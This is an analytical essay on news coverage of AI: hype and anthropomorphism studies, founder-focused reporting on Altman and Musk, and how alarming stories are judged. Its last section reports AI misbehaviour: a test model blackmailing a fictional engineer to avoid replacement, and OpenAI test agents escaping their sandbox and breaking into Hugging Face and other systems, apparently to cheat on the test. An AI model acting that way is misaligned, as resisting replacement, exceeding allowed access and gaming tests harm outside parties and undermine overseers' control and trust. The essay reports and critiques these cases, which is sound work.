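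Reporters can also be critical without quoting a critic. Of the articles that relied only on people with a stake, 21 percent still stressed costs, with the journalists supplying the objections themselves. The share was 38 percent at the Times and 7 percent at the Journal, although these percentages are based on few articles.

Investigations of AI companies rely heavily on former employees. Of the articles that cited a company's former staff, 56 percent stressed costs, compared with 30 percent of those that cited people currently in business. Grouping both under "industry" would hide this difference. Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles, and seven of those were mainly about costs.

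*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) studied how the Times and the Journal covered the effects of generative AI, and whom they held responsible for causing and solving its ethical problems. The two newspapers covered social and economic effects most often, and they placed responsibility on society more often than on individuals. That could be sensible or a serious weakness, depending on the story. An article about AI and unemployment can reasonably look to governments, but an article about a skipped safety test should try to find out who decided to skip it.

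### Does the press describe AI as if it were human?

Journalists often write that a chatbot "thinks" or "feels", and critics say this also hypes AI by making the software sound more capable than it is. The newsletter article *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* adds that such wording helps companies avoid blame. If a reporter writes that Claude "thinks" something, readers may forget that Anthropic decided how its model should respond.

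Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, checked how common this is. They collected 18,032 English-language articles about AI from 15 outlets, published between 2022 and 2024, and narrowed them down in stages:

1. They found 1,631 articles that were mainly about large language models, the technology behind chatbots.
2. Software analysed the grammar of these articles and picked out 2,188 sentences with a language model as the subject.
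3. Coders marked the sentences that presented the model as doing something of its own accord. These came from 742 articles, or 45.5 percent of the 1,631.
4. A dictionary of words about the mind, with further checks by hand, left 144 articles that described the model as having human-like mental abilities.

Those 144 articles are 8.8 percent of the articles about language models and 0.8 percent of all 18,032 articles in the collection. The first percentage is the fairer measure because most of the collection was not about chatbots. None of the articles attributed feelings to a model. The Times, The Straits Times and the news agency AFP used mental language more than other outlets, but the researchers found no significant difference between regions.

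The true share may be somewhat higher, because a method that looks for sentences with the model as the subject would probably miss a phrase like "the chatbot's desire to please". Still, the study is fairly strong evidence that these outlets rarely talked explicitly about machine minds. Journalists also rarely rejected the idea outright, since only about 6 percent of the sentences denied that the model could do something.

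Nguyen and Wischnewski also found that articles described AI in human terms for different reasons. Some repeated a company's language, and others used the terms as convenient shorthand. Others were hostile, as when a writer attacked chatbots by accusing them of a human vice, calling them "bullshitters". The number of human terms in news coverage therefore doesn't show how much the coverage hypes AI.

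Choosing words has also become harder since 2024. When AI agents broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, verbs such as "tried" or "hid" may have been the shortest accurate way to describe some of what they did. Reporters can use these verbs without suggesting that the software is conscious, but they should also name the company that built the agent and the people who were supposed to be watching it.

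### Drama and inevitability

João Magalhães and Rik Smit think "hype" is the wrong word for much of this coverage. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes their study of The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. The journalists were fascinated by ChatGPT, but they also wrote about power struggles among governments, companies, experts and citizens. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães and Smit call this a "mediated technological drama", in which journalists both report on the conflict and take part in it.

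All three newspapers assumed that AI would transform society whatever anyone did, although nobody knew how it would turn out. Magalhães says this served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology. Whether they should have is a judgement about what readers need, and a content analysis cannot settle it. But a count of positive and negative articles would miss the assumption he identified, because even a very frightening article can treat a company's plans as inevitable. The pace of AI development, at least, is partly a choice, as Anthropic showed in November 2026 when it announced that it had put off training its next model.

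### How often do journalists write about extinction?

The most useful evidence on whether the press spreads fear of AI comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched a database of online news for English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024, and were able to download 42,853 of them from 168 news sites in 27 countries. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 articles that reported a harm or risk, summarise each one, and sort the summaries into categories. An article could count in several categories.

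| Kind of risk | Share of articles reporting a harm or risk |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy, bias and copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
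| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranked fifth of six kinds of harm, appearing in about one in 14 of the articles that reported any harm. Across all 42,853 articles, the share was under 3 percent. Journalists wrote about jobs, elections, privacy and discrimination far more often, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that they routinely skip practical problems to write about existential risk.

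The ranking is only approximate, despite the decimals. The researchers had 12 categories but kept only the six in which GPT-4o found at least 70 percent of the examples that people had found. Its average F1 score across the categories was only 0.60, and a manual check found that it had put about 15 percent of the summaries in a plainly wrong category. Paywalls also blocked many articles, so newspapers that charge readers are probably under-represented. The method also counts a passing mention of extinction the same as a long front-page story about it.

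Political leaning made a modest difference. Among articles that reported a harm, existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of those from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-leaning ones. In Australia and its neighbours, the figure for right-leaning outlets was 23.1 percent, but the sample included very few articles from those outlets. Existential risk was most common in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9 percent, and least common in Africa.

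*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, covered the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same period. It has no separate figure for existential risk. Its much higher figure, 20 percent of the American articles that reported a harm, is for "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that includes both extinction and ordinary unreliability. Within that category, left-leaning American outlets wrote, for example, about how easily people could break ChatGPT's guardrails, while right-leaning ones wrote more about AI annihilating humankind or escaping control. GPT-4o classified articles much more reliably in this study, with an F1 score of 0.90, probably because it had only seven broad categories to choose from.

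In the United States, economic, social and environmental harms again came first, at 37 percent, followed by deliberate misuse at 31 percent. The two studies share a team, a news database and a period, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

### Is American coverage unusually gloomy?

Piper and Pearman compared articles from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published from January 2022 to early September 2024. They used GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to state the moral of each story in a sentence and to judge its tone. North American stories were more likely to have morals about risk, greed or bias, and less likely to have ones about progress or cooperation.

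North American articles about AI may have been more negative because the region's journalism was more negative in general, not because its journalists were more worried about AI. The researchers estimate that a North American article about AI had a 33 percent chance of being negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other three regions. But North American articles that matched the search but weren't about AI had a 41 percent chance of being negative, so journalists there were less negative about AI than about other subjects.

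When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. The adjustment may go too far, because warning about AI often makes a story's tone negative. Adjusting for tone therefore removes some of the concern about AI that the researchers wanted to measure. The comparison with other subjects is better evidence, although those articles also came from a search for "AI", so they are not a fair sample of all news.

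A foreign press that covers AI positively is also not necessarily a neutral standard. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a content analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found plenty of national pride and almost no discussion of risk. Compared with that coverage, most reporting that checks a company's claims would look negative.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers read and what they counted.

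| Study | Outlets | Date of articles | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues | Six, British | Eight months, up to 2018 | Topics and sources |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three American dailies | July 2021 to June 2022 | Benefits, costs, sources and grandiose language |
| Piper and Pearman | 12 in four regions | January 2022 to September 2024 | Morals and tone |
| Allaham and colleagues | 168 free news sites in 27 countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | Kinds of risk |
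| Nguyen and Wischnewski | 15 in several regions | 2022 to 2024 | Human-like descriptions |

Findings depend on the year studied because ChatGPT changed both the amount of AI coverage and its subject. Some studies found more emphasis on risk afterwards, but Vicsek and colleagues also cite one in which positive coverage still dominated. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a study of 30 years of New York Times coverage in which concern about losing control of AI and hope for benefits such as better healthcare both grew. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* summarizes the same study as a shift from optimism to criticism, which leaves out the growth in hope.

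Some researchers analyse only headlines. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) built an index of "AI anxiety" from the headlines of European and American newspapers. Headlines are worth studying because many people read nothing else, but editors choose the most striking claim for a headline and leave the qualifications to the article. According to Vicsek and colleagues, so many articles appeared after ChatGPT's launch that most researchers analysed only headlines or parts of the text. Part of the apparent rise in fear could therefore come from the switch to headlines, though nobody seems to have tested this by coding both the headlines and the full text of the same articles.

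The average tone of AI coverage also depends on the mix of subjects. In the North American articles Piper and Pearman studied, coverage of AI was most negative in stories about politics and more positive in stories about healthcare and computer chips. If chip companies have a good year, AI coverage as a whole becomes more positive even if no reporter's view of AI has changed. Stories about safety claims are probably a small part of any general sample, so coverage could be favourable on average even if nearly every safety story were alarming.

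More uniform rules would make such studies easier to compare. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) proposes sorting frames into four groups: how journalists define a technology, how new they say it is, what using it is like, and whether they judge it good or bad. These groups would help with tone and framing, but researchers would still have to agree on which outlets to sample.

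### What nobody has counted

None of the studies in the table covers news published after 2024. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses Wall Street Journal articles up to December 31, 2025, but only to test whether news about AI risks helps explain stock returns. Apart from narrow samples, such as one of articles about the Musk trial, no content analysis seems to cover 2026, so nobody has measured how newspapers reported the agents' escapes that summer, the calls for a slowdown or OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. Claims that coverage in late 2026 is hysterical, or too soft on the companies, are therefore based on impressions.

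The older percentages are a poor substitute. Existential risk was almost absent from the 2021 and 2022 articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied, when few public figures talked about it. By the autumn of 2026, the head of Anthropic was calling for a slowdown and AI agents had hacked outside organisations. If researchers find that frightening articles became more common in 2026, they will need to work out how much of the increase comes from journalists' choices and how much from events.

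None of these studies tested whether the articles were accurate. Coverage can be frightening or glowing without being sensational or hyped if the model really did break out of its test environment or the drug really works. To test accuracy, researchers could check all the coverage of a single system card against the card itself and record how often journalists exaggerated a test result, left out a limitation or simply repeated the company's summary. The work would be slow, but a few hundred articles would be enough to start. Counting articles also can't show how readers respond to warnings, which would take experiments.

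## Why does so much coverage centre on company founders?

Academic counts of AI coverage mostly stop at 2024, but CARMA, a firm that monitors the media for public relations departments, has counted articles up to June 2026. Its analyst Jennifer Sanchis examined 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 countries and territories for *Perceptions of AI* (2026). Elon Musk received 30 percent of the attention given to ten well-known chief executives, followed by Sam Altman with 28 percent and Dario Amodei with 17 percent.

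These shares do not closely follow the companies' importance in AI. Musk's company xAI received only 6 percent of the coverage of AI companies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, got 3 percent of the attention to executives, though Google received 16 percent of the company coverage. This is partly because Musk was in the news for many reasons and CARMA's ten executives did not include Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Still, a colourful founder seems to attract coverage that the company alone would not.

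Attention can also move quickly. In 2025, OpenAI received 22 percent of company coverage and Anthropic 4 percent, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's share slipped to 21 percent and Anthropic's rose to 17 percent, mostly because of Anthropic's public fights with the US government.

CARMA sells advice on publicity, so it has a reason to present attention as something good messaging can earn. Sanchis writes that Anthropic's "good guy" positioning finally worked, but a dispute with the Pentagon would have been news whatever Anthropic's image. The figures are also rough. In the report's summary, chief executives make up almost half of the people commenting on AI, but in its chart they make up 30 percent.

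### Why reporters write about founders

Founders are easier to write about at length than AI models, which are very large files of numbers, or boards, which meet in private. Reporters can describe a founder's childhood and appearance, and find former colleagues who will talk. They can also reuse parts of the story from earlier coverage. Cooperman (2025), in *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World*, notes the "shorthand milestones" that journalists use for Altman, who fixed the family VCR at three and learned to code at eight. When Fortune (2023) summarised one profile of him, its reporter recognised the "familiar picture of the highly driven tech CEO". Readers can follow such a story without knowing anything about AI, but much of it would read the same if the company were in another industry.

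Founders also draw readers. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, a subscription newsletter on the technology business, made *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* free to read. He explained that Altman was "of much higher interest than me" and should not be the reason people subscribed.

Companies decide who gets to interview their founders, and when. In August 2025, OpenAI offered Platformer an on-the-record dinner with Altman and other executives. The company had just launched GPT-5 and was facing what Platformer called the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Reporters can ask hard questions there, and if they decline the invitation, a competitor gets the quotes. But attending doesn't give them access to the test results and incident reports that OpenAI keeps private.

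### When an executive's honesty matters

The best reason to investigate founders is that a few of them hold great power that others struggle to check. Outsiders can't verify most safety claims that rest on internal evidence, so they have to judge how far to trust the people making them, and an executive's record of telling the truth is relevant to that judgment. Directors have a similar problem because they can only demand documents they know to ask for.

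OpenAI's founders themselves feared an "AGI dictatorship", in which one person had sole control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. During Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers she suspected that a number of people did not want to put humanity's future in his hands, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026).

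An executive's character is only indirect evidence about any particular safety claim, though. Many researchers produce the results in a system card. Those results may be accurate even if the chief executive misleads colleagues about their jobs, and a scrupulous chief executive doesn't guarantee that the tests were well designed.

### New York magazine's profile

New York Magazine published Elizabeth Weil's profile *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* in September 2023, after Altman had toured 22 countries as the face of ChatGPT. Weil joked that she was the "10-billionth journalist" he had spoken to that summer. Much of the profile is about his upbringing, his houses and cars, and his estrangement from his sister.

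Weil did cover OpenAI's governance, mostly using facts that were already public. The company had created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, raised a billion dollars from Microsoft and stopped releasing its training data and source code. The public had little say in such decisions. In Munich, Altman asked an audience whether OpenAI should make its next model, GPT-5, open source. They said yes, and he told them that the company was definitely not going to do that.

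The most useful passage on safety comes from Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who evaluates the safety of drones and nuclear plants. She said that reducing a technology's risks requires defining precisely what it can do. In her view, Altman stuck to generalities when he warned that AI might annihilate the world. That is a good objection to any company's warnings, but Weil did not describe any of OpenAI's safety tests, so readers could not tell whether its staff were more precise than Altman.

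Almost everyone in the technology industry who spoke to Weil asked her not to name them because they feared Altman's power. That fear is arguably a finding in itself, but these people mostly offered opinions. A venture capitalist compared Altman to a character in the television series *Succession*, and a friend called him the most ambitious sane person they knew.

Less than two months later, OpenAI's board fired Altman for not being candid with it. Nothing in the profile hinted at this. The directors had presumably kept their doubts private, so blaming Weil for missing them would be harsh. But apart from the company's founders, the only former director she quoted was Reid Hoffman, who talked about his first impressions of the young Altman.

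### The New Yorker's investigation

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz began with that firing. The New Yorker published their article, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, on April 6, 2026. They interviewed more than 100 people, including Altman more than a dozen times, according to Offline with Jon Favreau's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies*. Tech Brew reported that they also drew on memos Ilya Sutskever compiled in 2023 and more than 200 pages of notes Amodei took while working at OpenAI.

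Altman gave interviews for both articles, so access alone does not explain why the second is much tougher. Farrow and Marantz could question him about documents and colleagues' accounts. Some of their most critical material came from his own answers, as The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* pointed out.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the article at length in *OpenAI #16*, including the evidence for its main claims about governance and safety.

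| Finding | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft gained the power to block OpenAI from merging with another developer | Amodei's notes and his own account | Altman does not remember denying that the provision existed |
| A safety team got 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, not 20 percent | Four unnamed people who worked on the team or closely with it | OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for profitable work |
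| OpenAI recorded a director's vote against its new profit-making structure as an abstention | Notes from the time | OpenAI says several employees recall an abstention, and supplied the minutes |
| Altman had agreed to resign if Sutskever and Greg Brockman both asked | All three men | Altman disputes that this was a condition of becoming chief executive |

The Microsoft provision is probably the most important of these. OpenAI's charter said that if another developer came close to building safe AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's investment, Amodei made this commitment his top safety demand, and Altman agreed. Amodei then found the provision that let Microsoft block a merger. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud, and a colleague had to confirm it.

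Amodei now runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which is a reason for caution about his notes. But he wrote them before Anthropic existed, so commercial rivalry can't explain their contents, though a growing dislike of Altman might. Sutskever compiled his memos to persuade the board to remove Altman, so he had little reason to include episodes in which Altman behaved well. Farrow and Marantz acknowledged that neither set of documents contains a "smoking gun". Their case rests on an accumulation of incidents, many of which would look minor alone.

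The disputed vote shows how hard some of these incidents are to settle. The director, Holden Karnofsky, who is Amodei's brother-in-law, thought the new structure undervalued OpenAI's nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, and a lawyer then warned that his dissent might invite an investigation. The official minutes record an abstention. Minutes are usually better evidence than notes, but the accusation here is that someone changed what the minutes recorded.

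Unnamed sources matter most in the passages on Altman's character. One board member called him "unconstrained by truth", and several people independently used the word "sociopathic". NonZero Newsletter summed up the article as "tons of anonymous attestations" to Altman's duplicity. Readers have little way to check these judgements. The four people who described the safety team's computing power were also anonymous, but they gave a specific figure. Jan Leike, the team's former co-leader, also said on the record that the original promise was "a pretty effective retention tool".

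Another episode supports the idea that AI companies fear losing staff. In OpenAI's early years, executives discussed raising money by playing governments off against one another. They dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, a former employee, said Altman always gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the danger of provoking a war between great powers. Brockman says he was never serious about the plan.

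### How Altman and OpenAI answered

In the article, Altman often said he did not remember an exchange or that someone had mischaracterised it. He also said his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety, but that OpenAI would still run safety projects "or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the reporters asked to interview researchers working on "existential safety", a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

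That quotation, which critics enjoyed, is poor evidence that nobody at OpenAI did such work, because the term is not standard. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon replied that the company's alignment team was among its largest research programs and did much the same work as the team OpenAI had dissolved, but outsiders can't check that claim either.

Altman responded more fully a few days after publication, in a blog post prompted by an attack on his home. He called the article "incendiary", a word he later withdrew. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, he wrote that he was not proud of being conflict-averse or of how he had handled the previous board, and he apologised to people he had hurt. The passages TheWrap quoted do not mention the Microsoft provision or the missing computing power. The New Yorker's headline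 had asked whether Altman could be trusted, and it is much easier to respond with an apology to a question about character than to one about how OpenAI spent its computing power.

### Was any of it new?

The software developer Manton Reece found "very little new" in the article. Reece (2026), in *Sam Altman profile misses the mark*, called it a rehash of the board's two-year-old complaint about candour and said talented reporters had spent their time on "personality quirks and office drama". Reece had defended Altman in an essay the year before. But Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman obviously can't be trusted, also found only a handful of meaningful new details about the firing. Mowshowitz considered the article mostly fair, though written to make things look suspicious. *The OpenAI Files* had already gathered many of the older complaints in June 2025, as Nolan reported at the time.

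They are right that the overall picture was familiar, but the article added evidence. Farrow and Marantz gave a figure for the safety team's missing computing power, for example, and reported that the outside inquiry into Altman's firing had produced no written report. Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing, but an unnamed person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie".

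Reece's better criticism is that the real news became background to a story about Altman. In Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future*, Farrow told Couric that the story was really about a system in which money drives behaviour faster than anyone can oversee it. That is hard to reconcile with the headline. Some readers did find the larger subject. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed possible fraud, safety problems and national security, and asked whether any of the legal issues could change OpenAI's course.

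### The Musk trial as a contest

The trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026 put two famous founders in one courtroom. In a June article for Truthout, Andy Lee Roth of Project Censored, a group that criticises the mainstream press, examined 104 news articles about the case from ProQuest's U.S. Major Dailies, an archive of large American newspapers. Roth gives no coding rules and does not say how many of the articles fit his description, so his piece is an argument with examples rather than a content analysis.

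Roth objects to what he calls the contest frame. The most common version is the "race" between companies or countries, in which whoever builds AI fastest wins. He compares it to "horse race" coverage of elections, which research has linked to greater distrust and a less informed public. He found that coverage of the trial used the words "titans" and "blockbuster" and described what the two men wore to court. One New York Times article said the trial mattered partly because it showed how two men together worth more than $670 billion behaved under extreme pressure.

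He says reporters left out how AI is changing who holds power in society and how ordinary people could have a say in it. He notes one exception, a Times article that quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complaining that America regulates AI less than sandwiches.

Roth is arguing a position, and he recommends his own group's guide as a remedy. He also quotes the judge telling Musk's lawyers on the first day that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Reporters in the courtroom therefore had little safety testimony to cover, although their newspapers could have run separate articles on the subject. A lawsuit is also a contest, usually with a winner. Some coverage outside Roth's sample did look further. Ars Technica's *Musk and Altman face off in trial that will determine OpenAI's future* (2026), published before the trial, described the case as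 being about much more than big egos.

Still, treating the case as a fight made it easy to think the court had cleared Altman, when the jury had found only that Musk sued too late. The Washington Post quoted a lawyer who said that Altman had gone "toe-to-toe with the world's wealthiest man and won". Ray Seilie, a trial lawyer quoted in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), said the lawsuit's central question had gone unanswered.

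The author Karen Hao goes further than Roth. She argues that feuds among technology executives distract from the local fights that are actually obstructing those executives, according to The New Republic's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Are on the Same Side*. Her argument seems too dismissive of a trial that made so many internal documents public, but it is a fair complaint about articles on the founders' clothes.

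The "race" frame is harder for reporters to avoid because the companies really are racing. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI largely to build AGI before Google did, and Sanchis lists the "AI arms race" among the four leading narratives of early 2026. But a story about who is winning makes an extra month of safety testing look like falling behind. Coverage also goes wrong when reporters accept the race as an excuse. Anthropic, for example, said it dropped its pledge to hold back unsafe models because stopping alone would not help. A reporter can ask how far behind Anthropic's rivals were at the time, and whether the company had ever slowed down when it was ahead.

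### Would the findings survive a new chief executive?

Readers can test a founder story by asking which findings would still matter if someone else ran the company. Microsoft's power to block a merger would still matter because it was in a contract. So would the overlap between OpenAI's boards, since by April 2026 all but one of the directors of its nonprofit foundation also sat on the board of the business. It would also matter that OpenAI's tax filing no longer mentions safety among its most significant activities, which anyone can check without trusting Altman or his critics.

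Altman's mansion, the Negronis he drank while plotting his return, and the anonymous diagnoses of his personality all fail the test. So do his family's competitive board games in Weil's profile, although OpenAI's decision to stop publishing its source code, which the profile also covers, passes.

Some findings about a founder's honesty are also findings about the company. Mowshowitz quotes the article's account of Microsoft releasing an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it, and a director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it only because an employee pulled her aside. A more candid chief executive would presumably have told her, but the board would still have had no dependable way of its own to find out about a skipped review.

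The test is too strict when nobody can replace the founder. OpenAI's board tried to replace Altman in November 2023, but about 95 percent of employees signed a letter demanding his return, and he was back within a week. Musk later asked a court to remove him and lost. If a chief executive is that hard to dismiss, his character is a proper subject for reporters, provided they show what he could do because of it. The inquiry into Altman's firing is a good example, because he stayed in charge and the public never saw a full report of the findings.

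## When is an alarming story about AI justified?

Newspapers rarely mention human extinction when they write about AI, but a single story can still frighten readers more than it should. It is useful to call a story fear-mongering if it makes a danger seem more likely, closer or better established than its evidence allows. Readers can check this by comparing the story with its evidence, without guessing at the reporter's motives. Critics tend to judge by tone, which is less useful because a story can be terrifying and still accurate, or exaggerate a danger in calm language.

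Four questions follow from this definition:

- Did it happen in a test or in use? The answer affects how near the danger is.
- How often did it happen? Without a rate, readers can't tell how likely it is to happen again.
- Who says so, and with what interest? This affects how well established the claim is.
- What did the story leave out? An omission can distort any of the other answers.

Asking the same questions also exposes the opposite mistake, a story that makes a danger seem less likely, more distant or more doubtful than the evidence suggests. AI coverage between May 2025 and November 2026 contained both mistakes, sometimes about the same event.

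### The blackmail test

When Anthropic launched its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a 120-page system card. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, describes the test that got most of the attention. Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company and let it read emails showing that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, and it frequently threatened to expose the affair. Headlines said the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail".

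"Resorted to blackmail" is true, but without the word "test" it suggests a real victim. "Will scheme" is worse, because it turns a result from one invented situation into a prediction about everyday use. *СМИ* (2025), from the Russian-language outlet Holod, was more accurate. It explained that the emails were fake, but then said the model had tried to blackmail an Anthropic employee, when the target was a fictional engineer.

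Goldman's "frequently" was fair. Anthropic's system card reported blackmail in 84 percent of runs in a version of the scenario where the replacement shared the model's values. But Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only accept its replacement or use blackmail. When it had other options, it tended to email pleas to managers instead. Estimating the risk to ordinary users from the 84 percent figure would also require knowing how often they put a model in such a constrained situation, which nobody had measured.

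Anthropic was the only source for the test. Goldman reports that the company mostly got a backlash, with some people saying the results made them distrust the model, although a frightening result arguably also advertises a powerful product. She worried that competitors would respond by publishing less. OpenAI had just released a model without a system card, and Google had published a system card weeks late.

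Many stories also understated the problem by treating blackmail as a fault of Claude. A month later, Anthropic reported that models from several other developers also resorted to blackmail in similar tests. Readers who saw only the May headlines could easily have concluded that Anthropic, the company that published the most, had the most dangerous model.

The test was still worth reporting. Safety tests exist to find bad behaviour before it hurts anyone, so a reporter who waited for a real victim would have reported it too late. Adding "in a fictional scenario" to the headline would have fixed most of the problem.

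### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the police without knowing whose models were responsible, according to the TIME article *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

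Readers needed to know how OpenAI had set up the test. In *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, Metz reported for Bloomberg that the company had deliberately lowered the models' safeguards and told them to attempt difficult attacks. The models targeted Hugging Face because they expected to find answers there that would help them cheat. None of this excuses the break-in, but someone who believes that ChatGPT attacked a company during an ordinary conversation will think the danger is more immediate than it is.

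Booth's article called the incident the kind of loss-of-control scenario researchers had long worried about, but it also said that the immediate consequences were limited and that missing details made the severity hard to judge. Booth quoted Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and former OpenAI contractor, who said that software test environments are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was not truly sealed off. If she is right, the incident is evidence about OpenAI's security as well as its models, and a headline about an AI "escaping" leaves out the company's part in it.

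OpenAI's own wording also made the danger seem nearer. It first called one of the models "pre-release", which sounds like a product on its way to customers. A week later, OpenAI (2026) updated its statement to say the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

A melodramatic story can still understate how serious an event was. Free Times' *OpenAIs AI Escapes Sandbox, Hacking Hugging Face* (2026) compared the incident to a science-fiction script but described OpenAI's internal test as a joint evaluation with Hugging Face. The mistake made the attack sound less serious than it was, since a partner in a test has presumably agreed to some risk.

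The first reports understated the incident in more important ways, mainly because they depended on OpenAI's account. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and Metz's article accurately relayed what the company said. Five weeks later, OpenAI published a technical report with much worse news. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks before the attack and decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents had also broken into some of OpenAI's own systems and into accounts elsewhere. OpenAI found evidence that its training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour.

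Reporters could hardly have known most of this in July, but on July 24 an unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The August report supported that claim, and in September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In this case the anonymous source gave readers a better idea of the problem than the company's first statement did.

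It is much harder to say how often models do such things. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Those 19 could have come from 50 attempts or 50,000. Anthropic gave a better sense of scale when it disclosed that its models, too, had broken into real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs.

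A low attack rate is not very comforting when a company carries out many test runs. If a model attacks an outside system in one run out of 10,000, the company should expect about 14 attacks in 141,000 runs. A story that describes only those attacks makes the models look out of control, while the rate alone makes the problem look negligible.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that AI developers sincerely thought the technology might wipe out humanity before 2030, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

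Coxon made a claim about what AI researchers believe and implied that they are right. He is a good witness to their beliefs because he worked at both companies, and people who stayed at Anthropic backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Another employee, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

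It is unclear whether they are right. Hubinger's 10 percent is a judgement rather than an observed rate. He is well informed and sees unreleased models, but colleagues with the same fears may also influence him. The summer's break-ins make it more plausible that companies could lose control of a model, but they are a long way from extinction. Coxon made one prediction that people can check fairly soon. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he told The Wall Street Journal that things could already be out of control by the end of 2027.

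In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), two of the outlet's founders acknowledged that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise" and said they were publishing them because lawmakers ought to know what the people building AI expect. That is a good reason to run the story. The headline was also accurate, since insiders had given this warning, but people who saw only the headline missed the caveat.

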